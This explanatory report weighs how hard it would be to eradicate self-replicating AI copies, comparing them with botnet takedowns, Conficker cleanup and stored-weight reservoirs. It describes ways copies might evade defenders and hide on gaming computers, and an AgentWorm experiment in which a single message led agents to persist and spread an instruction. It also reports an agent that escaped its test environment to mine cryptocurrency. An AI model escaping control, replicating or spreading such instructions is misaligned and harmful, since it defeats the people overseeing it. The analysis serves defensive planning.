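Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later used it to sell other criminals access to infected computers. They sent spam with Word documents attached, and anyone who opened one and allowed its macros (small programs inside the document) to run infected their computer. The operators of TrickBot, another botnet that had started in bank fraud, were among those who benefited.

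In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the several hundred servers that ran Emotet, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Investigators had traced about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since the previous April. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that police replaced the Emotet file on the botnet's servers with one they had written. Infected computers downloaded it as a routine update and from then on contacted the police instead of the operators.

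Police also had the program delete itself at 1 p.m. on 25 April. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, which led this part of the operation, used the three months before that to collect evidence and give owners time to clean their machines thoroughly. Owners still had to remove any other malware Emotet had installed, because the police file did not remove it.

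Few botnet takedowns have been as complete as this one, which ended the operators' control and also removed the program. But police did not catch the person they believe was in charge. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police had identified two participants by the end of January. According to The Hacker News, investigators were still asking the public about the alleged mastermind, known as "Odd", in June 2024, including the question "What is his current product?"

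Emotet returned on Sunday 14 November 2021. At 9:26 that evening, security analysts monitoring TrickBot saw it try to install an unfamiliar file that had been compiled about 35 minutes earlier. cyber.wtf's *tl;dr* (2021) identified the file as a new version of Emotet with different encryption. Emotet's operators had kept the source code, and TrickBot's operators had many infected computers to put it on, so the new botnet did not grow from infections that the uninstaller had missed. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites a security firm's view that the Conti ransomware gang had pushed for the revival because it had relied on Emotet to get into victims' networks.

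TrickBot could help because it had survived its own takedown. In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 servers they had identified as central to the botnet. The operators tried to add 59 more, and the partners disabled all but one. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) says the operators also turned to a rival gang to distribute their malware. TrickBot lasted until February 2022, when its servers shut down after months of inactivity, according to Malwarebytes' *TrickBot takes down server infrastructure after months of inactivity* (2022).

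The revived Emotet did well until July 2022, when Microsoft began blocking macros in documents from the internet and infections fell sharply. WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023) describes how the operators tried one kind of attachment after another without finding anything that worked as well. In March 2023 they sent Word documents with macros again, though most recipients' computers would have blocked the macros. The botnet went quiet the next month. The security company ESET, which publishes WeLiveSecurity, thought the most likely reason was that the operators had no effective way to infect computers, though it could not rule out a holiday or a change of ownership. If ESET was right, one change to a default setting hurt Emotet more than the loss of several hundred servers, because the operators could not reverse it the way they could replace servers.

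### Qakbot

Qakbot's operators, who also sold access to infected computers, lost their botnet in August 2023. The FBI routed the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to make infected computers download an uninstaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports more than 700,000 infected computers and the seizure of $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, but it mentions no arrests.

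Cisco Talos found that Qakbot's operators had been running a separate malicious email campaign since the beginning of August and continued it after the takedown, which suggested that the FBI had not reached the system they used to send email. According to SC Media's *New QakBot phishing campaign appears, months after FBI takedown*, Microsoft reported in mid-December that Qakbot itself was back, in a small campaign against the hospitality industry that had begun on 11 December.

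Qakbot's customers had alternatives too. A similar program called Pikabot was already in use before the takedown. Campaigns that spread it increased in the last months of 2023, and Trend Micro's *A Look Into Pikabot Spam Wave Campaign* suggests that it was a replacement for Qakbot.

In 2025, American prosecutors charged Rustam Gallyamov, of Moscow, with leading the group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* alleges that Gallyamov carried on without a botnet after the takedown. The group allegedly flooded companies with spam, tricked employees into granting access to their networks, and installed ransomware. The indictment alleges attacks as recent as January 2025. If the charges are true, the group kept attacking companies even though the FBI had come close to eliminating Qakbot.

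### Arresting the operator

Kelihos, a spam botnet, allows a rare comparison between sinkholing a botnet with and without arresting its operator. Defenders sinkholed it in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and a new version appeared each time. In April 2017, Spanish police arrested its operator, Peter Levashov, in Barcelona, and the FBI sinkholed the botnet again. It did not come back. This is only one case, but the arrest probably made the difference, since sinkholing alone had failed three times.

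An arrest achieves much less once other people have the program. Mirai built botnets out of cameras, routers and similar devices. In September 2016, one of its creators published the source code on HackForums, a hacking site, apparently to have an innocent explanation for possessing a copy. Three weeks later, a Mirai botnet attacked an internet infrastructure company and made Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many users. Three men admitted their part in creating Mirai and helped investigators, and a court sentenced them to probation in 2018, but other criminals have continued to build botnets from the code. Other people already have copies of open-weight models, just as they had copies of Mirai after its code was published.

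Researchers who measured spam from internet providers' networks found that most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks. The effects lasted longest when the takedown included a seizure. *Marked for Disruption* (2021), which reviews this work, warns that operators who escape prosecution may rebuild their botnets in a form that is harder to take down.

### How quickly attacks recover

The best measurements come from another criminal business, "booters", which are websites that charge customers perhaps $10 to $20 a month to knock other people offline by flooding them with traffic. Most booters bounce traffic off badly configured servers rather than using a botnet. They are still a useful comparison for a population of independent AI copies, because researchers can count the attacks week by week and the market consists of many competing operators with nobody in charge.

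Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used decoy servers, which booters mistook for badly configured ones, to count attacks. They modelled the trend and seasonal variation in the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the model's predictions. Each of the five they found coincided with a police action, a court sentence or the closure of a forum. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, applied a similar model to four sets of attack data to study two later rounds of seizures.

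| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| An American court sentences a Mirai author, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
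| The FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| American authorities seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear effect | – |

Because Collier and colleagues looked for falls first and explanations afterwards, some of the matches could be coincidences. Other events in the same years had no clear effect, including the arrest of vDOS's two operators in September 2016. Attacks tend to fall around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the figure for December 2022 as an upper limit. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) studied the December 2018 seizures with traffic data from internet providers and an internet exchange, and also found only a temporary reduction. Police action can also provoke attacks. After Dutch police led the operation against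 Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks.

The seizures of December 2022 took down 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Twenty-five of them came back, typically within a day, but their new sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. The total number of attacks still recovered, because the two biggest booters had not been seized and small new ones made up the shortfall.

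The other 23 never returned. Most of their operators disappeared, though two gave up openly and offered their source code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. When police seized another 13 domains in May 2023, every affected booter was back within days. Many of these had already survived the first round, and Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may drive out only the less committed operators. Such selection would also affect AI copies if some were better than others at noticing and evading an eradication campaign.

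These operations worked partly through deterrence. In the first half of 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets continued to rise. An AI copy has no career to protect and cannot go to prison, so a campaign against AI copies might be able to deter only the people who release or shelter them.

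### Rats and cockroaches

Warfarin, a poison that stops blood from clotting, came into use against rats around 1950. Its main advantage over older poisons was that it takes several days to kill. Rats avoid a new food if they feel ill soon after trying it, but they did not connect their illness with something they had eaten days before. In 1958, warfarin failed to kill the rats on a farm in Scotland because they were genetically resistant, and resistance later turned up in many other places. Chemists developed stronger poisons of the same type in the 1970s, but within about a decade some English rats could survive the weaker of these new poisons.

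Some cockroaches have evolved to avoid poisoned baits. In the mid-1980s, pest controllers began using baits that combined a slow poison with sugar, which worked very well at first. By the early 1990s the baits were failing in some buildings, and the entomologist Jules Silverman discovered that the cockroaches there would not eat glucose. Their offspring refused it too, so the aversion was inherited rather than learned. Researchers later found that glucose triggered the nerve cells these cockroaches use to detect bitter tastes.

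Learning is much faster than evolution but usually doesn't spread far. One bad meal can teach a rat to avoid a bait, and its young may avoid it too, because they tend to eat what the adults around them eat. But rats across the city learn nothing from this. AI copies, by contrast, could leave notes for later copies, as the small models in Anthropic's experiments did, and send those notes anywhere in seconds.

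A campaign can sometimes finish before evolution undermines it. When WHO launched its malaria eradication programme in 1955, it already knew that mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT, and it planned to finish spraying before resistance became widespread. In many countries it failed to do so, but it had years to try. By contrast, TrickBot's operators were adding replacement servers within days, and half of the seized booters took about a day to come back.

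### AI copies as their own operators

An AI copy could be both the program on the machine and the operator who adapts it. When police took down the Kelihos botnet, they could arrest one man and expect the botnet to stop adapting. But each AI copy in a population might be able to rewrite its own software, look for new ways to spread, or return to machines that their owners had cleaned.

But an AI copy that acts as its own operator is also easier to reach than a human operator. The FBI could send an uninstaller to Qakbot's victims but could not reach the people in charge that way, because they were not on those machines. Wiping the machine an AI copy runs on removes both the program and its operator. If defenders ever did to every copy what German police did to Emotet, no operator would be left to rebuild the population, unless a person restarted the model from a stored file. An AI population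 might therefore be harder to fight than Emotet during the campaign but less likely to return after it.

The Toronto worm tried new methods when a target resisted, which is strong evidence that copies would adapt to that kind of obstacle. But nobody has tested whether copies can adapt to being hunted, because none of the experiments included defenders. Emotet's operators had to work out that investigators were studying the botnet, and responded with new encryption and modules that checked whether each infected machine belonged to a real victim. The worm only had to choose a different flaw in a server, which is a much narrower skill. To adapt as Emotet's operators did, a copy would have to notice that other copies were disappearing, work out how the defenders were finding them, and change whatever had exposed them.

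Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, which should help defenders. A message that persuades one copy to reveal where it is running should often work on others. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere used small open models to compute strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training, and the same strings worked on several companies' much larger models. Defenders could also rehearse by downloading an open-weight model and testing tactics on it thousands of times, which police could never do with Emotet's operators.

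However, copies with the same weights do not always behave identically. In Palisade's tests, the same model given the same task refused on some runs and cooperated on others. A trick that caught 95 per cent of copies would leave 5 per cent to multiply, and these might include copies that someone had retrained. Shared weaknesses would make most of the population easier to remove, but probably not the last few copies.

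Copies would also make mistakes. Guan and colleagues report that small models may try to gain administrator rights on machines they have not yet broken into. Such errors waste time and leave traces for defenders, but larger models make fewer of them. Human operators made mistakes too. Emotet's operators sent out macros that were blocked, and for some 20 years Sality's operators kept a protocol that let strangers into the network. A population of copies could make many mistakes and still do better than these operators.

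Copies might be able to recover from a removal campaign without coordinating. The booter market recovered because many small operators each set up on their own, with nobody organising them. Copies that failed to agree on a plan might attack the same machine several times and alert its owner, or they might compete, as botnets do when they delete rival malware from the devices they infect. Coordination would help copies share what they had learned about the defenders, so disrupting it would slow their adaptation without necessarily reducing their numbers.

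Defenders would also have AI. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and wrote working fixes for 43 of them. Models have improved a great deal since then. Guan and colleagues propose adapting their worm to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker reaches them. Repairing weaknesses first is the best defence against a program that adapts its attacks, and what happened to Emotet after July 2022 suggests that closing a popular route of attack can work even against skilled people.

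AI would speed up some parts of a removal campaign more than others. During the operation against TrickBot, Microsoft and its partners could find a new server, identify the company hosting it, choose a legal procedure and have the server disabled in less than three hours. One hosting company acted within six minutes of notice. That would be fast enough against copies that take days to double, but the partners were dealing with 128 servers and had already been to court. AI could help find thousands of infected machines and draft the requests to shut them down. Judges, hosting companies and owners would still have to act on them, and might take longer over each request if some of the machines belonged to hospitals.

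## Unpatched machines and stored copies as reservoirs

A patch protects a machine only if somebody installs it, so a worm can survive for years on machines that nobody maintains. These machines are a reservoir, a place the eradication campaign doesn't reach and from which the worm can spread again. AI copies could also survive there if models small enough to run on such machines became able to spread. Stored copies of a model's weights would be a second reservoir, since the weights are a file and people keep copies of files.

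### Why worms outlive their patches

Some computers go unpatched because the software vendor has stopped issuing patches. Microsoft ended general support for Windows XP in April 2014, but hospitals and factories kept using it to run scanners and machine tools whose software required it.

Other computers could be patched, but nobody remembers they exist. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* describes a law firm that had trouble with its internet phones. The trouble led an administrator to old Windows XP machines on the same network as the conference rooms, which the firm might otherwise never have looked for. All of them carried Conficker and were constantly trying to break into the computers around them.

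Cleaned machines can also catch a worm again. A company that restores its computers from a disk image older than the patch reinstalls the flaw every time, and an infected USB drive can reinfect machines after years in storage. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines picked up Conficker again after a reboot, so it wrote a "vaccination" program to keep the worm out.

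Owners who notice no harm have little reason to do this work. A takedown can make cleanup less likely because it ends the crimes that might have prompted owners to act.

### The Conficker outbreak

Microsoft released the patch on 23 October 2008, and Conficker appeared about four weeks later. At first it spread only over networks, through the flaw that the patch closed. On 29 December its creators released a version that also spread on USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords. The patch did not close these routes, so the new version could infect even up-to-date machines. Conficker also turned off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocked the websites where owners might have found help.

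In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet domains formed the Conficker Working Group. The group mainly worked to register or block all 250 web addresses that the worm tried each day. In March the worm's creators used two small mistakes by the group to update part of the botnet. The updated machines chose from 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates to one another. In April many of them began offering a fake antivirus program for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. Police arrested several people connected with the fraud in 2011.

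The group still prevented the creators from controlling most of the machines. A review funded by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security called this the group's greatest achievement and its inability to clean the machines its greatest failure. According to SecurityWeek, the review added that complete cleanup may have been unrealistic.

### Six years of cleanup data

Asghari and colleagues obtained the sinkhole's records covering February 2009 through September 2014. Because the creators had abandoned the worm, changes in the number of infections mostly reflected what owners and internet providers did. The researchers compared 62 countries by the average number of infected addresses each hour, which limits double counting.

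In a typical country, infections kept growing until about the end of 2010, two years after the patch, when the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. The median country's rate was 37 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent in the slowest countries and over 50 per cent in the fastest. At the median rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to shrink to one.

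Six countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national schemes in which internet providers told customers about infections and helped remove them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker peaked lower or declined faster in those countries. With only six countries, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit, and much of Germany's work on Conficker came before its centre opened in 2010. But a scheme that could eradicate the worm would probably have had a visible effect.

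The schemes did receive Conficker data, at least in Germany and the Netherlands, and most of the infected machines were on the networks of participating internet providers. Two North American providers that ran their own notification programmes told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after removing it.

Infection rates did vary with the general state of a country's computing. Differences in technological development and unlicensed software use accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. Other things being equal, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections as countries with little. People who run unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that one will disable their copy. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend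 installing security updates by default on every machine, licensed or not.

Replacing old computers did not eliminate Conficker quickly either. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with infected machines seem to have kept them longer than other users kept theirs. A forecast based on the average computer's lifespan would underestimate how long the last infections persist.

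Machines still infected with Conficker were worth cleaning even though the worm had become nearly harmless. About 15 per cent of the addresses infected with Gameover Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, also appeared in Conficker's records. The overlap was 6 per cent when the researchers compared the lists day by day. Finland has warned owners of infected machines since 2005 and has had low infection rates for years. Asghari and colleagues credit its persistent effort, though Finland is also rich, and richer countries tended to have fewer infections anyway.

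Later counts are hard to compare. DomainTools reported more than 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after the outbreak, and eWeek reports about 600,000. The most recent worldwide figure seems to be from the security company Trend Micro, which recorded 2,564,618 infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop (2017). That figure counts infections over a year rather than infected machines at one moment, and one machine can catch the worm many times, so the higher number does not mean that the worm had started growing again.

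### WannaCry after its kill switch

WannaCry had a kill switch, perhaps unintentionally. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to contact a particular web address and stopped if it got an answer. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address on 12 May 2017, the day of the outbreak, and after that most new infections did no damage.

The worm stayed on the machines it had reached, however, and the switch did not work on networks that blocked the connection to the address. Altered versions that ignored the switch soon appeared. In 2019 the security company Sophos counted more than 12,000 variants of WannaCry and blocked 4.3 million infection attempts in one month. In nearly all the variants it examined, the part that encrypts files was broken, so they could spread but not hold files for ransom. This probably helped them last, because victims who could still open their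 files had no reason to call for help.

A variant that fails to encrypt can still do damage. In August 2018, one stopped production at several factories of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, after staff connected a new machine to the network without scanning it first.

### Devices that nobody updates

The number of machines that could carry Conficker fell as people replaced old versions of Windows. For threats that infect cheap connected devices, new purchases can replenish the reservoir.

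Mozi is a peer-to-peer botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices that appeared in 2019. In late 2023 someone, possibly its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent the devices an update that removed the malware, and many people thought the botnet was finished. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, reports an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies found about 17,000 in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019.

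Nobody seems to be running Mozi any more. Mohammed and colleagues saw no new versions and no new instructions during their study, and the most recent flaw it exploits dates from 2022. Half of the infections they tracked lasted less than about ten hours. The number of infected machines still stays level, so Mozi's reproduction number must be about 1.

The 2023 update could reach only devices already in the botnet, while vulnerable ones kept coming online. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues ruled out changes in how the provider assigns addresses and suspect that a batch of old devices had joined the network. They also warn that someone could revive the botnet. Most of the infected devices are still set to report to a web address that is offline but remains registered.

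Some devices are already infected when customers buy them. BadBox malware is built into the firmware (permanent software) of cheap Android television boxes and other devices, so a factory reset does not remove it. Germany seized and sinkholed the botnet's servers in December 2024. Three months later, researchers at Human Security described a successor, BadBox 2.0. NCSC Ireland reports that Shadowserver has since sinkholed nearly three million devices. Google sued the alleged operators in July 2025 and put the total at more than ten million.

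Sinkholing does not repair these boxes. Usually the only remedy is to throw the box away, and its owner may see no reason to do that while it still plays films. As long as shops sell infected boxes, a country that cleared every home would have to start again. This would fail Bomford and O'Brien's second condition, that no animals arrive from outside.

### Start-up files

Malware can also persist in the settings that tell another program what to do when it opens. Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads among programmers, used this method in 2026. Programmers build software from ready-made packages downloaded from public libraries such as npm. The worm steals the credentials programmers use to publish packages, then publishes infected versions. NHS England's *Supply Chain Attack Affecting Numerous npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) dates the worm's first two waves to 29 April and 11 May and lists packages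 from the French AI company Mistral among those affected.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the worm added itself to the start-up settings of the coding agent Claude Code and the editor Visual Studio Code. It then searched the computer for other projects and changed their settings too. Deleting the infected package therefore did not remove the worm, which could run again the next time the programmer opened the agent or the editor.

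The libraries could remove infected packages quickly. In a further wave in May, GitHub, which runs npm, removed 640 infected packages and cancelled 61,274 credentials, according to Microsoft (2026). GitHub could not clean programmers' own computers, so NHS England told developers to check the settings folders themselves. A later variant infected more than 400 packages. Microsoft advises organisations hit by it to rebuild the standard images they use to set up new machines, because otherwise each new machine might carry the worm. Microsoft also found that the variant sometimes installs a component that can destroy data if the owner cancels a stolen credential, so the order of the clean-up steps matters.

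Mini Shai-Hulud is ordinary malware and needed the coding agent only to start it. In AgentWorm, an experiment Matsuoka describes, AI agents did the spreading themselves. A single message persuaded them to write an instruction into their own start-up files, follow it after restarting and pass it on to other agents. The full sequence succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials. Once in the file, the instruction survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Filters that stopped an agent from carrying out the harmful part of the instruction could still leave it able to infect others. Running the agents in temporary environments, where they could not change the permanent start-up file, stopped the spread completely.

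Only text, not model weights, spread between machines in that experiment. Each agent used a model that its owner had already chosen to run, so a search for stolen weights would have found nothing wrong. Defenders would also have to check what instructions the legitimate agents on a machine have.

### Stored weights

An open-weight model's main reservoir is the public website it came from. Palisade's agents sometimes downloaded weights from Hugging Face, and removing the model from the site would have blocked those downloads. But Air and colleagues note that in most successful runs the agent copied the weights directly, and the new copy then needed nothing from outside. Removing the model from the site would not have affected those copies.

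Taking down a file also doesn't recover the copies that people have already downloaded. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it about a day later because the team had skipped a required safety test. By then people had downloaded the weights, and some put the model back online. Microsoft had no reason to pursue them. A government trying to remove a dangerous model would press much harder, but it would have to find private disks whose owners may have left no record of what is on them.

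People also compress models to run on smaller machines, retrain them or merge them with others, and each result is a new file that a search for the original would miss. Matsuoka points out that such derivatives and offline copies may stay in use after a developer withdraws the model. Backups can also reinfect a server that a company has wiped, if they contain the weights and the software to start them.

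Switching off a machine stops a copy from running but leaves it stored there. If the copy has set itself to start when the machine does, it will run again once someone restores the power. A computer left switched off in a cupboard throughout the campaign could restart the population a year later.

### What would start a stored copy

A stored file becomes a running model only when a person or an automatic process starts a program that loads it. To spread, the model also needs access to tools and either an instruction or a tendency to copy itself.

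| Where the weights are | What could start them as an AI copy | What defenders could do |
|---|---|---|
| An infected machine that is switched off | The machine's start-up process, when power returns | Block it from the network until someone has checked it |
| A backup of an infected machine | An administrator restoring the backup | Scan backups and rebuild from older ones |
| Online storage that an escaped copy rented | Another copy, a timed task or a paid accomplice | Ask the storage company to close the account |
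| A public download site | A surviving copy, or a person who wants to release one | Remove the model, though others may upload it again |
| A private disk | A person who wants to release one | Very little in advance |

In the first two cases, someone can bring the copy back without meaning to, as when an administrator restores a server to repair it. These stored copies are the most similar to the neglected machines that Conficker infected, and defenders would have to deal with them even if nobody wanted to restart the model. There are far more copies on public sites and private disks, but almost none of them will ever do any harm.

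Defenders can sometimes keep stored copies from running without deleting them. Conficker spread on USB drives partly because older versions of Windows could launch a program from a drive as soon as someone plugged it in. In February 2011 Microsoft distributed an update that turned this feature off for USB drives, and infections by malware that relied on it fell by more than half within months. Infected drives still held the worm, but plugging one into an updated computer no longer started it automatically.

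This would not stop a person who releases a copy deliberately. Suppose 100,000 people have the weights, and each year one in 100,000 of them releases the model. There would then be about one new release a year. Persuading half of the holders to delete the file would lower this to one every two years if those who deleted it were as likely to release it as those who kept it. The reduction would probably be smaller, because someone willing to release a dangerous model is unlikely to delete it on request.

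Removing the running copies would still be worthwhile. A new release starts from one machine, and defenders who noticed it early would face a handful of copies instead of a hundred thousand. But as long as new releases remained likely, defenders would have to keep watching for them, so the result would be elimination rather than eradication.

A stored model may become less dangerous with time, because its weights stay the same while people fix the flaws it knows how to exploit. A modern antivirus program stopped the Conficker file that turned up in August 2026. If a stored model became too weak to spread against current defences, people could stop guarding against it without deleting any copies. But old flaws can remain open for a long time, and Mozi still spreads through some that are years old. A stored model could also become more dangerous as hardware gets cheaper, or if someone retrained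 it or gave it better tools. A copy could also look up newer flaws, as the Toronto worm did.

Deleting files makes more sense for a model whose weights were never public. If such a model escaped from a company's servers, the only copies outside the company would be those it had made itself or those people had taken from infected machines. Defenders could look for these copies by checking each machine they seized for records of where it had sent the weights. They would need to do this before wiping the machine, which would destroy the records.

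## Whether hardware needs would make AI copies easier to remove

Conficker could survive on almost any neglected Windows computer, but few machines can run a powerful AI model. If escaped copies could run only on a limited number of valuable machines, defenders would know roughly where to look, and the owners would want their machines back.

Rohlf (2024), a software security researcher, made an early version of this argument in *AI Replication*, noting that an agent would have to buy or steal processors, storage and memory before it could replicate. Rohlf thought autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could yet break into other people's systems. Palisade's agents and the Toronto worm have since done that, at least against targets that researchers had prepared.

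The argument about hardware has held up better. In 2026 Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos was "not currently feasible, due to the intense resource requirements involved". Nolan reports that some leading models are thought to have more than 5 trillion parameters. Models of that size must run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor them and shut them down.

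### Memory and transfer times

The memory a model's weights take up is simple to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and people often round them to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, which makes the model slightly worse. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.5 gigabytes and one with a trillion needs 500 gigabytes. This arithmetic fits the models in the experiments fairly well. Palisade's 119-gigabyte file for a model with 122 billion parameters is just under 8 bits per parameter. The one-billion-parameter model that Saxton ran at home would be 500 megabytes at 4 bits, but the file was 768 megabytes, probably because compressed files keep some weights at higher precision. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

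The table assumes 4 bits per parameter. A slow home connection uploads about 10 megabits a second, and a good office or data-centre connection carries 1,000 or more.

| Parameters | Size of weights | Transfer at 10 megabits a second | Transfer at 1,000 megabits a second | What could run it at a useful speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 1 hour | 36 seconds | A good laptop |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 3 hours | 2 minutes | A gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card |
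| 122 billion | 61 GB | 14 hours | 8 minutes | One data-centre GPU with 80 GB |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 4.6 days | 67 minutes | A server with eight such GPUs |
| 5 trillion | 2,500 GB | 23 days | 5.6 hours | At least four such servers |

A trillion-parameter copy would be hard to upload from an ordinary house but could be transferred between two data centres in about an hour. A server with eight GPUs can draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as eight average American homes. That much power use would be easy to notice in a small office but is normal in a data centre.

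Speed depends mainly on how fast the machine can read its memory. To produce one token, the processor has to read every weight that the model uses for that token, which is 13.5 gigabytes for the 27-billion-parameter model. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most about 250 tokens a second for one user. A fast gaming card could produce about 75, and a desktop computer without such a card perhaps 6 or 7.

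Some models use only part of their weights for each token, which reduces how much data must be read from memory but not how much memory is needed to hold the model. The Gemma model that Anthropic's researchers split across 15 television boxes has 26 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion for each token. Even so, the boxes produced only 0.39 tokens a second, because their memory is slow and each box had to wait for the previous one to finish its part.

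### What a copy could do at 0.39 tokens a second

At that speed, 10,000 tokens take about seven hours. A 200-word scam email would take 11 or 12 minutes, so the copy could write about 125 a day. A long programming task with many failed attempts could plausibly require a million tokens, which would take a month.

The boxes might not stay together that long. Suppose each box has a 1 per cent chance of being unplugged by its owner on any given day. The chance that all 15 would still be running is about 35 per cent after a week and about 1 per cent after a month. A copy could keep spare boxes ready to replace the missing ones, but it would then need more devices for each working model.

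Anthropic's researchers estimated that a smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, would need 28 to 51 hours on such hardware to get inference running on one new device, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026). They also considered a population that controlled two million TV boxes, as many as the Kimwolf botnet had at its peak. At 15 boxes per copy, that would support about 133,000 copies, but their combined computing power would equal only about 40 H100s, the number in five ordinary data-centre servers.

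So a population could be enormous by the standards of botnets and still do little thinking. It would struggle to investigate a removal campaign and respond within hours, as Emotet's human operators could. But a television box runs ordinary programs at normal speed, so a slow model could write a program and leave it running. The model would take about 43 minutes to write a 1,000-token script, which could then scan for vulnerable devices or flood a website without further help. Criminals have done a lot of damage with botnets of cheap devices that ran no AI model.

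### Where the suitable machines are

A few large companies own most of the chips that can run the biggest models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, and companies have installed many more since. Gaming computers are much more widely scattered. The games shop Steam has about 130 million monthly users, and its hardware surveys suggest that 1–2% of them, or roughly two million, have a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

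| Place | Rough scale | Largest practical model at 4 bits | Who might notice a copy | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Most of the world's AI chips | Any | The cloud company, or the customer whose account it uses | The cloud company, in minutes |
| Small cloud providers | Probably hundreds of firms | About 1 trillion on one server | The provider, if it looks | The provider, or the company that houses its servers |
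| Company and university servers | No reliable count | About 130 billion on one 80 GB GPU | The organisation's own staff | The organisation |
| Gaming computers | About 2 million with 24 GB cards | About 40 billion | The owner, from noise, heat or slow games | The owner, or the internet provider by cutting the connection |
| Phones | Several billion | Up to about 8 billion | The owner, from heat and a flat battery | The owner, or the phone's maker through an update |
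| Television boxes | At least 2 million vulnerable ones, judging by Kimwolf | About 30 billion across 15 boxes | Mostly the internet provider | The owner, or the internet provider |

Phones are the most numerous devices but a poor place for a copy to hide. As Rohlf notes, iPhones and Android phones keep each app from reading the others' data, so a program that gets onto a phone cannot easily take it over. Gaming computers seem a better refuge because they are powerful, idle for most of the day and usually not professionally monitored. Criminals already use them to mine cryptocurrency, sometimes with programs that pause to avoid notice when the owner opens the list of running tasks.

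According to Live Science, researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba described an experimental AI agent in December 2025 that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. They learned of it because the company's cloud firewall reported suspicious traffic from their training servers. The agent was easy to detect because it was on a monitored company network and was doing something the company had no reason to do.

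### What cloud companies and internet providers can detect

A cloud company knows which account rents each machine, how the account pays, how busy the GPUs are and how much data goes in and out. It usually doesn't look at what customers run, and some of its products encrypt a machine's memory so that the company can't. An AI copy would also look much like a normal customer. Thousands of businesses download the same open-weight models and run them around the clock, so scanning for a particular model's weights would turn up mostly legitimate users. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to detect because the mining program often connects to a known mining service.

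A copy might therefore be easier to detect from its network traffic than from the model itself. A rented server that repeatedly sends out a 60-gigabyte file and probes strangers' machines for flaws looks like an attacker whatever software it is running. A copy that had stopped spreading would be much harder to detect.

Cloud companies can also check who their customers are. The biggest ones generally make new customers apply before they can rent GPUs, while some smaller ones accept cryptocurrency and ask for little more than an email address. The leading models that AISI tested in 2025 struggled with the stricter identity checks. But models have improved since then, and a copy could also buy a stolen account or pay a person to open one.

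In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very large models. More than a year later it had not finalized the rule. The reporting requirement would have missed most AI copies anyway, because running an already trained model would not trigger it.

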